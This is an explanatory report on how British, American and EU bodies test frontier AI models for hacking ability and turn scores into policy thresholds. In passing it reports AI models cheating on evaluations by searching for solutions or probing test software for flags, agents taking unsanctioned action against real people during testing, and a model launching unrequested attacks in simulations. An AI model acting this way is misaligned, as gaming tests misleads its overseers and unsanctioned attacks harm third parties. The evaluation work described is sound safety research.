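# Using AI cyber-capability evaluation results as thresholds for government action

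## Which governments test AI models for hacking ability, and what for

A cyber-capability evaluation is a structured test of how well an AI model can carry out the tasks people use to attack or defend computer systems. Since 2023, agencies in the United Kingdom and the United States have run such tests on frontier models, the most capable models of their day, often before the public could use them. The European Union has since given one of its offices the legal power to do the same. If a model breaks into a simulated company network and works its way through it without human help, officials have to decide who may use the model, how much of the result to publish, and whether hospitals, banks and utilities need better defences before such models spread. The score alone doesn't settle these questions, so someone has to decide beforehand how high a score matters and what should happen when a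 model reaches it.

### The testing bodies

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023, building on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023) gives its founding mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI), and it gained a team for research on criminal misuse, as GovInsider reported in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. AISI is a research body, not a regulator, and cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. As of October 2026 no British statute obliged developers to cooperate with it, so companies that give it models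 before release do so voluntarily. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The American counterpart is the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created at President Biden's direction, also in November 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives it a mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, including cyber ability. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after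 President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The mandate on NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is nearly word for word the one from 2025. Assessments that the centre published before the change carry the name CAISI.

CAISI has no founding statute. Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill to give it one, and he told colleagues that it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* coverage. It receives $10 million, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November 2026. The centre had no permanent director at the time, and two former officials told the AP anonymously that the administration had asked CAISI staff to report informally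 to a White House office. Despite its small budget, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers shared all of those unreleased models voluntarily.

President Truman created the National Security Agency (NSA) within the Department of Defense in 1952 to intercept foreign communications and protect the government's own. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden directed the NSA to develop classified tests of how much AI models could add to offensive cyber threats. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models are "covered frontier models", the US label for models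 whose cyber ability passes a classified threshold.

Developers may decline to give the NSA a model, and the order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance for release. But Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment for the label, and may never learn of it. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that companies face "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". His objection applies most to models already on the market, which the agency can presumably test like any other customer. An unreleased model is harder to test without the developer's help, and the Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned of gaps in coverage if major developers do not take part. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director told reporters that the agency wanted access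 to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

Only the European Union's AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate. The European Commission set it up in early 2024 within its directorate for digital policy, and its powers come from the EU AI Act of the same year. Under the Act, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must test those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If a company's documents are not enough, the AI Office may run its own evaluation and require access to the model. The Commission may order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and may fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could start using these powers. They cover many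 kinds of risk, including cyber offence, which is listed in the code of practice that accompanies the Act. Most published government test results on hacking ability have come from Britain and the United States, where testers depend on developers' voluntary cooperation.

### What the testers measure

These tests mainly use capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, in which the solver must exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. A program checks the string the model submits, so no human needs to judge the attempt. Each task tests one or a few skills, such as spotting a flaw in a web application or breaking a badly built cipher. AISI uses both CTFs and cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where testers can safely let a model attempt a whole attack. The model may have to find a way in, steal a password, move from one machine to the next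 and reach a protected database, and an early mistake can make all the later steps fail.

How well a model does in either setting depends heavily on how the testers run it. They set a token budget, the maximum amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a fragment of a word), and a tight budget can end an attempt that was about to succeed. They also choose the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and software scaffolding that draw out the model's full ability. The AI Security Institute found that on a public benchmark of software-engineering tasks in late 2024, the best outside scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best minimally equipped models. The institute acknowledges that its own tests may generally underestimate what models can do at their best.

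Test results also depend on a model's safeguards. These are the refusal training, filters and monitors that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to attack the practice system at all, and its low score then doesn't measure its skill. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. Outside testers who have only the public product cannot test these versions.

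Any government can test the same open-weight model without asking its maker, because anyone can download the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Attackers can also download open-weight models and remove the safeguards on their own machines, and no government can recall copies that are already in circulation.

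### From a score to a decision

Acting on a test result takes two further steps, a threshold and a decision. The test produces a score, such as the share of tasks the model completed. The threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a specified action should follow, and the decision is that action. A government can do well at one step and badly at the next. Excellent measurements are of little use to an official who has never settled what level would be alarming, and a threshold with no action attached describes a worrying model without establishing what the government should do about it.

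The decisions concern access, disclosure or response. Access decisions determine who may use a model. In 2026, the Trump administration required Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Disclosure decisions determine what testers tell the public. In June 2026, administration officials directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Response decisions strengthen defences without restricting the model. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US cyber agencies called on industry and government to speed up upgrades to the country's digital infrastructure after AI developers had disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use,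 as reported in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

None of these accounts describes a government acting because a published score crossed a published threshold. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Anthropic model's capabilities but no test result. The pause on CAISI's reports was to last while the administration put the new executive order into effect, regardless of any model's score. The December statement followed disclosures by companies. Basing decisions on test results in this way is a useful standard to hold governments to, but it does not describe well how they acted in 2026.

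### Why hacking ability came first

AISI and CAISI also test whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. On some measures, models overtook specialists sooner in those fields than in cyber. AISI found that models outscored biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions at the start of 2024, but it did not see a model complete an expert-level cyber task until 2025. Yet the American system centers on "covered frontier models", a category defined by cyber ability alone. The speed of progress therefore cannot fully explain the focus on cyber.

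Governments test AI models for hacking ability partly because it is easy to measure. In a capture-the-flag task the model either retrieves the flag or does not, and a computer can check thousands of attempts overnight. To test whether a model can write usable laboratory instructions, AISI had to score the text on a ten-point scale and then have people try out a selection in a laboratory. Even with perfect instructions, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Hacking tests and real attacks both take place on computers, so a model that takes over a practice network has done something close to the harmful act itself, though practice networks may be easier targets than defended ones.

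Cyber ability is also unusually dual-use. Attackers and defenders need the same skill to find flaws in software, and almost every organisation that runs software has flaws to repair. A government that kept a strong model from everyone would therefore deprive defenders of it too. Executive Order 14409 has the NSA identify the models most useful to hackers, but it also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities gain access to those models where appropriate. Biology is dual-use as well, but far fewer people need a virologist's skills to protect themselves. Much of the argument in cyber policy is about how long defenders should have a model before everyone else gets it.

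That head start is less useful the faster models improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, a figure AISI called an upper bound and has since shortened. Even at that rate, models that can complete one-hour tasks are followed within a year by models that can complete tasks of nearly three hours. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts two real attacks from 2025. A criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, and a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI do 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Both accounts rest on Anthropic's own investigations, but they gave officials cases with identified victims, which they had lacked for biological risks from AI.

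### The Seoul commitment

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from more than two dozen countries undertook to work out together the point at which the risks from a frontier model "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". Jackson and colleagues found that by January 2026 nobody had published a single authoritative and generally accepted set of such thresholds. Companies had published their own in the safety frameworks that developers promised at the same summit, but these differ in kind as well as in level. OpenAI, Amazon and others describe what a model would have to be able to do, Meta starts from the damage that could result, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had acknowledged cyber risk without setting a threshold for it. Jackson and colleagues judged that the industry's thresholds typically lacked grounding in specific threats and that governments' thresholds were vague.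 Five months later the United States ordered its own threshold and classified the process behind it, so the other governments at Seoul have no public American threshold to adopt or dispute.

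## How cyber tests produce a score

Because the United States keeps its own test secret, the fullest public account of how a government produces a cyber score comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has had to make its tests harder as models improved. According to its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it started by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks and then built cyber ranges. AISI publishes success rates on the CTF tasks and counts of the steps a model completes on a range. It also converts the CTF results into a time horizon, an estimate of how long a task a model can handle.

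### Capture-the-flag tasks

AISI's full suite had 96 CTF tasks in July 2026. Besides web attacks and codebreaking, they test skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Technical non-expert tasks suit someone like a data analyst, who is used to computers but knows little about security. Apprentice tasks call for roughly one to three years of work in cybersecurity, practitioner tasks for three to ten, and expert tasks for more than ten, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. These labels are approximate, and AISI's trends report of December 2025 described an apprentice as someone with less than a year's experience.

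Older models were never tested on the newest tasks, so the institute uses a subset of 70 tasks for comparisons over time: 18 technical non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and only 8 expert.

Each attempt runs as a loop. The model reads the task and writes a command, the surrounding software runs the command in the practice system and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. A long attempt produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier turns with a summary that the model writes. When the model submits a flag, the software reports whether the flag is right but gives no hint about partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team mostly from AISI, describes this procedure for 71 of the tasks.

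The institute gives a model up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on practitioner and expert tasks. It runs five attempts at each task and averages the results, though for models older than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it averaged ten attempts on the easier levels. AISI reported that under these rules Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time. If the suite then had the same eight expert tasks as the July subset, 73% would correspond to 29 successes in 40 attempts, which is a small sample for such a prominent figure.

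AISI staff also read the transcripts before they publish a capability score. They have good reason to, because every model tested in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for a solution or probing the test software for the flag.

### How the token budget changes the score

To tell a lack of skill from a lack of tokens, McFadyen and colleagues record the point at which each attempt first succeeds and plot the share of successes against the tokens used:

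S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeded and 0 otherwise, and κᵢ is the number of tokens attempt i had used when it succeeded. The term 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 once the budget t is large enough to include that success. One set of long attempts therefore shows what the score would have been at every smaller budget. If the curve is flat by the end, more tokens would probably not have helped under that set-up. If it is still rising, the score is a lower bound.

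On the CTF tasks, the success rate was still rising for all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined, including Mythos Preview. They counted a success rate as rising if it grew by at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. Even at 50 million tokens, the institute had therefore not found the limit of what these models could do.

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations, reported that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could carry it across a threshold. Reports of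 a cyber score therefore need to state the token budget.

Governments could afford to run tests with higher token budgets in early 2026. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,500 per model. The total would rise with more tasks, attempts or models.

### The cyber ranges

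AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines on four subnets. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model gets a standard kit of hacking tools and usually ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens.

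Counting steps gives a model credit for partial progress, which a CTF task doesn't. But the average step count can hide large differences between attempts. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, so its seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

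The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office technology, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

A month later the institute had results for a newer checkpoint of the same model, a version saved after further training and supplied by Anthropic. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the earlier Mythos checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* pointed out that a later version of a model can change the estimate of what frontier models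 can do without any new release. An official who relied on the April result would have had an outdated score for the same model.

In July 2026, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They ran it on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. They compared it with GLM-5.2 and the strongest US models, which they did not name in the results for The Last Ones. They disabled the US models' system-level safeguards, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

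| Model | Result published by | Full completions of The Last Ones | Average steps (of 32) | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI, April 2026 | None | 16 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | AISI, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | 73% on expert CTF tasks; Cooling Tower unsolved |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | 100% on five of the six longest CTF tasks, at 2.5 million tokens |
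| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | AISI, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – | Cooling Tower solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | None reported | 11 | 24% on ExploitBench |
| Kimi K3 | CAISI, July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 32% on ExploitBench |
| Strongest closed-weight US models, unnamed | CAISI, July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | Full control of the target on 20 of 41 ExploitBench tasks, on average |

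*A dash means that the publication in the second column states no such figure in its text.*

By the time of the Kimi K3 test, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed The Last Ones, which no model had managed before Mythos Preview. The range was also becoming less useful for separating the strongest models. In April, Mythos Preview's performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that the later checkpoint levelled off before that limit, and its average of 28.5 out of 32 steps left little room to show improvement.

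AISI's blog announced no further CTF or range scores from August to late November 2026. Its September post on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covered how often the model carried out unrequested attacks in simulations, which is a question of behaviour, not skill. Developers continued to publish their own results. Anthropic reported that on its internal tests Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded the cyber performance of Mythos 5, but those results cannot fill the gaps in the table because the tests are different.

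### From task scores to a time horizon

Success rates on a fixed set of tasks are hard to track over several years because the tasks become too easy and testers replace them. The cyber time horizon instead expresses results as a task length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI first assigns a length to each CTF task. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then looks at how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer and finds the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI leaves the ranges out of the calculation because there are only two, too few to fit a trend.

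The institute fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities. In the usual form of such a fit, the probability that a model solves a task of length L is

p(L) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln L))

where a reflects the model's general level of skill and b how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for L gives an 80% horizon of ln L = (a − ln 4) / b. A model that fails often on long tasks and rarely on short ones gives a clear value for b. If a model almost never fails, b is close to zero and the data hardly constrain the horizon at all.

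In spring 2026, the strongest models could solve even the longest tasks in AISI's suite. Only six tasks in the suite take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once the testers removed the cap. AISI could tell that both models had long time horizons, but it didn't have longer tasks to find where their success rates would start to drop, so the upper ends of its error bars became very large. A government can use a result like this to say that a model can do at least so much, but not to tell how far the model is beyond that level or which of two such models is stronger.

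AISI limits every attempt to 2.5 million tokens when it computes time horizons, even on the practitioner and expert tasks that get 50 million in its other tests. It does so partly to compare new and old models under the same conditions, and partly because the latest models succeed so often without a cap that it could not calculate a horizon for them. The capped figure understates what a model can do, and AISI's use of simple scaffolding around the model lowers it further.

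A tight token cap also cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. Going by the exponents in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a task that takes a person twice as long needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, across AISI's cyber tasks and a set of software tasks from METR, a research non-profit. No model completed The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. If running out of tokens causes many of the failures, the horizon partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve CTF tasks with fewer tokens, so some of the growth in the horizon measured under a cap may come from efficiency and not from new skills.

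For the best models, AISI estimated a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate needs some caution because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours. Unless AISI had added longer tasks since then, the estimate depends on extending the fitted curve beyond anything the models attempted.

### How fast the horizon has grown

To estimate the pace of progress, AISI takes the horizon of the most capable model at each date and fits an exponential curve, H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t the time since then and d the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before they answer. The horizon grows almost sixfold in a year at the newer rate and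 almost threefold at the older one, so a defence programme that allows a year for preparation would face models with about twice the horizon if the newer rate holds.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend had implied. AISI said in May 2026 that it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It had little means of finding out because both models were at the edge of what the suite could measure.

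The estimated doubling time from before the jump seems fairly solid. Leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software tasks, which test related but broader skills, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. But the cyber trend rests on a small number of models, and there are few human timings for the longest tasks. The institute calls the curve an imperfect model, not a prediction or a fixed law.

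The doubling time also depends on the token budget. AISI found that, for models from the year to mid-2026, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones do. That shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Officials who take 4.7 months as the speed of AI progress in hacking are therefore using a figure for models on a small budget, which a well-funded attacker could exceed.

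### Networks without defenders

The ranges have no staff watching for intruders and no defensive tools such as endpoint detection, which is software that looks for suspicious activity on individual machines. Models are also not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. On The Last Ones, a model can keep making mistakes until its tokens run out, even though a clumsy scan or a string of failed logins could lead the security team on a well-run network to cut off an intruder's access. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first. CAISI adds that the range contains an intentional attack path, whereas an intruder in a real network can't be sure that one exists.

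AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone had directed it to do so and given it network access. AISI said it could not tell whether the model could break into a well-defended system. The joint assessment drew the same limited conclusion about Kimi K3 from that model's single completion.

Officials can still act on such a result, because small, poorly defended networks are presumably common among the hospitals and local utilities that governments worry about. The lack of defenders inflates the results by making the ranges easier than many real targets, while token limits and simple scaffolding lower them. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger. A full completion doesn't prove that a model could bring down a bank, but it would be a mistake to dismiss it because the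 network was artificial.

AISI has said since April 2026 that it intends to test models on hardened ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response, but in July it reported that its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. It expects undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and the July results suggest this had already begun. It also plans to track how well AI-driven vulnerability searches work on real systems.

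Some work on more realistic tests had started by then. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff had models look for configuration errors in the institute's own cloud systems. This tested the models on real infrastructure, though as helpers to the defenders. AISI also compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs, and later disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during the testing. On 1 October 2026 AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

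## Turning a score into a threshold

When a model completes The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, officials learn that the model can take over one undefended network after someone has given it access. Before restricting the model or warning hospitals, they also have to judge things the score doesn't measure: who would use the model for attacks, which targets those people would choose, and how much the model would add to the tools they already have. They also need some reason to think that the action would prevent part of the damage.

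### What a passing score leaves out

A state intelligence service already has skilled hackers and would mainly gain speed and scale from a strong model, while a criminal with little training might gain an entirely new ability. A range run measures neither gain, because the model works without human help. Jackson and colleagues criticise developers' thresholds for often leaving unclear whether they apply to a model working alone or to one used by a novice or an expert. Tests without expert attackers may also understate the risk.

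The danger a model poses depends as much on the targets as on the user. AISI limited its conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended systems, so officials need to know how many such systems their country has and what those systems run. They have to get that information from health services and utilities, because no test of the model can provide it.

The added benefit is the hardest premise to settle, because officials must first choose what to compare the model with. If attackers can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good, restricting a better one achieves little. But Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each new model only with earlier AI can gradually normalise risks that people would once have refused to accept. Each model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last, even if the total increase over two years is large. Comparing models with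 what attackers could do without any AI would show that increase.

### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest threshold is a fixed score, such as completing a cyber range in at least half of attempts. Developers know in advance what result would trigger action, and another laboratory can repeat the test. But models can pass a fixed score quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on it in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A government with a threshold of 50% would have had about three months between a score well below it and one well above it.

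A fixed score also works as a threshold only while the test remains sound. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark of known Chrome flaws, so the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, where a model has seen test material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). A government that writes a benchmark into its rules needs a way to replace it.

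Governments could instead act when a model does much better than its predecessors. This would catch sudden advances, which AISI was founded to watch for, and it would still work after a change of test if testers reran the older models on the new one. But it can miss steady progress. If the trigger is a rise of 25 percentage points over the previous model, six successive models could go from 20% to 70% in steps of 10 points without setting it off. Small samples can also produce jumps by chance. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts. If they had been equally able, chance would still have split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

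A threshold based on a model's margin over freely available models suits decisions about access, because the margin measures what attackers would gain from the restricted model. On The Last Ones in July 2026, the strongest US models led the open-weight Kimi K3 by 11.5 steps. The margin is a poor guide to defence, because a hospital has to withstand the best tool an attacker can get, whoever made it. When a stronger open-weight model appears, the margin shrinks and the closed model may drop below the threshold, even though attackers have become more capable.

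Experts who use scores to inform their judgement can also consider evidence that a formula leaves out, such as a model finding a new flaw during a test of old ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a "holistic risk assessment process" of this kind, with feedback from outside experts and government agencies where appropriate. But developers can't easily predict the experts' decision, and two panels may disagree about the same evidence. Commercial or political pressure can also sway a panel's judgement more easily than it can change a published number. A fixed score could still be useful as the point at which the experts must meet and explain their decision.

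### Compute and revenue thresholds

Laws on AI have mostly used quantities that are easier to establish than hacking ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. It found that, as of January 2025, AI-specific thresholds relied primarily on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million.

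A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but testers can measure hacking ability only once there is a model to test, and harm to the public only after release. A compute threshold can therefore trigger duties during training, such as guarding the model against theft.

Training compute is a weak guide to what the finished model can do. Training methods become more efficient, and developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Developers have also shifted computation from training to use, and a training compute figure doesn't reflect how much better models get at hacking with a larger token budget. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute may work best as an easy first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely.

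Thresholds based on revenue or staff numbers mainly spare small firms from paperwork. The US Fair Labor Standards Act, for example, exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from its record-keeping duties. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general company-size thresholds for AI, because small developers such as DeepSeek can build influential models while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. A revenue threshold can show which companies can afford to comply, but it doesn't measure whether their models can carry out cyberattacks.

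Besides compute, the EU's regulator can consider benchmark results and the number of business users, and a scientific panel can issue alerts about models below the compute threshold. These provisions determine which models the law covers, but they don't attach a particular response to a particular hacking score. The American cyber threshold relates more directly to the risk but is classified, so neither system has a public test score at which the government will act.

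In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's data, and Pachocki said that transformative abilities in fields such as cybersecurity had emerged below 0.8. He wants developers to commit to stopping at an agreed limit until they can monitor models better. He acknowledged that developers use different data and that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering perplexity. Perplexity therefore shares one of compute's main faults, because it doesn't reflect gains that come from how people run a model.

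### When ten attempts are too few

Suppose a government will act if a model completes a cyber range in at least half of its attempts. This threshold applies to the model's underlying success rate, which is the share of attempts that would succeed over a very large number of tries. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of that rate.

An exact 95% interval shows how rough. For k successes in n attempts, the lower end is the rate p_L at which k or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate p_U at which k or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

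Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) · p_Lⁱ · (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p_Uⁱ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n attempts succeed. The table applies these formulas to the two Mythos Preview results on The Last Ones and to invented results with similar success rates and more attempts.

| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval | Position relative to the 50% line |
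|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% | Unsettled |
| 12 of 40 | 30% | 17–47% | Below |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% | Unsettled |
| 24 of 40 | 60% | 43–75% | Unsettled |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 49.7–69.7% | Unsettled, narrowly |
| 72 of 120 | 60% | 51–69% | Above |

Neither real result is enough to show which side of the threshold the model is on. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many attempts, and the number needed depends on how far the model is from the threshold. About 30 attempts are enough at an observed rate of 30%, but it takes more than 100 at 60% and about 2,400 at 52%.

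Even if a range attempt cost $100, ten times the average for AISI's long capture-the-flag attempts, 120 attempts would cost $12,000, far less than the cost of wrongly holding back a major model. But extra attempts only reduce the error that comes from luck. They can't show how the model would perform against defenders, and 120 attempts on one range give little evidence about other networks. If a government had six ranges, twenty attempts on each would be a better use of the same money.

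A threshold also needs a rule for results whose interval includes it. If the government acts unless the whole interval is below 50%, both Mythos Preview results lead to action. If it acts only when the whole interval is above 50%, neither does. The choice between these rules can matter more than whether the threshold is 40% or 60%, and officials should make it before they see a score.

### How costs move the line

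Officials rarely need to be 95% sure before they act. A simple decision rule is to act when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of serious harm if the government does nothing, L is the loss that the action would prevent if that harm were otherwise going to occur, and C is the cost of acting. The cost includes whatever defenders lose when they can't use the model. Dividing by L gives the same rule as a threshold for probability: act when p is greater than C/L.

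To apply the rule to a test result, officials have to turn the score into a probability of harm. Suppose that before the test they consider every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After 3 successes in 10 attempts, the chance that the true rate is at least half is about 11%. After 6 in 10 it is about 73%. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the probability of serious harm within a year is 20% if the model is above the line and 4% if it is below. For the better result,

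p = 0.73 × 0.20 + 0.27 × 0.04 ≈ 0.16

and the same sum for 3 in 10 gives about 0.06. The costs and losses in the next table are invented too.

| Possible action | Cost (C) | Loss prevented (L) | Act if p exceeds | After 3 of 10 (p ≈ 6%) | After 6 of 10 (p ≈ 16%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn hospitals and pay for urgent repairs | £20 million | £400 million | 5% | Act | Act |
| Release to vetted users first | £80 million | £800 million | 10% | Wait | Act |
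| Withhold the model for a year | £300 million | £1 billion | 30% | Wait | Wait |

With these numbers, a result of 3 in 10 justifies the warning even though the model is probably below the line. A result of 6 in 10 doesn't justify withholding the model, and further attempts couldn't change that, because even a model certain to be above the line carries a 20% risk. A single label such as "dangerous" would hide these differences. Setting a separate score threshold for each action makes more sense, with less burdensome precautions starting at lower scores.

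L depends on the tools attackers already have. If they could download an equally capable open-weight model, withholding this one might prevent only £100 million of losses. Withholding it would then cost more than it saved, even if harm were certain. The case for repairing hospital systems would be at least as strong as before.

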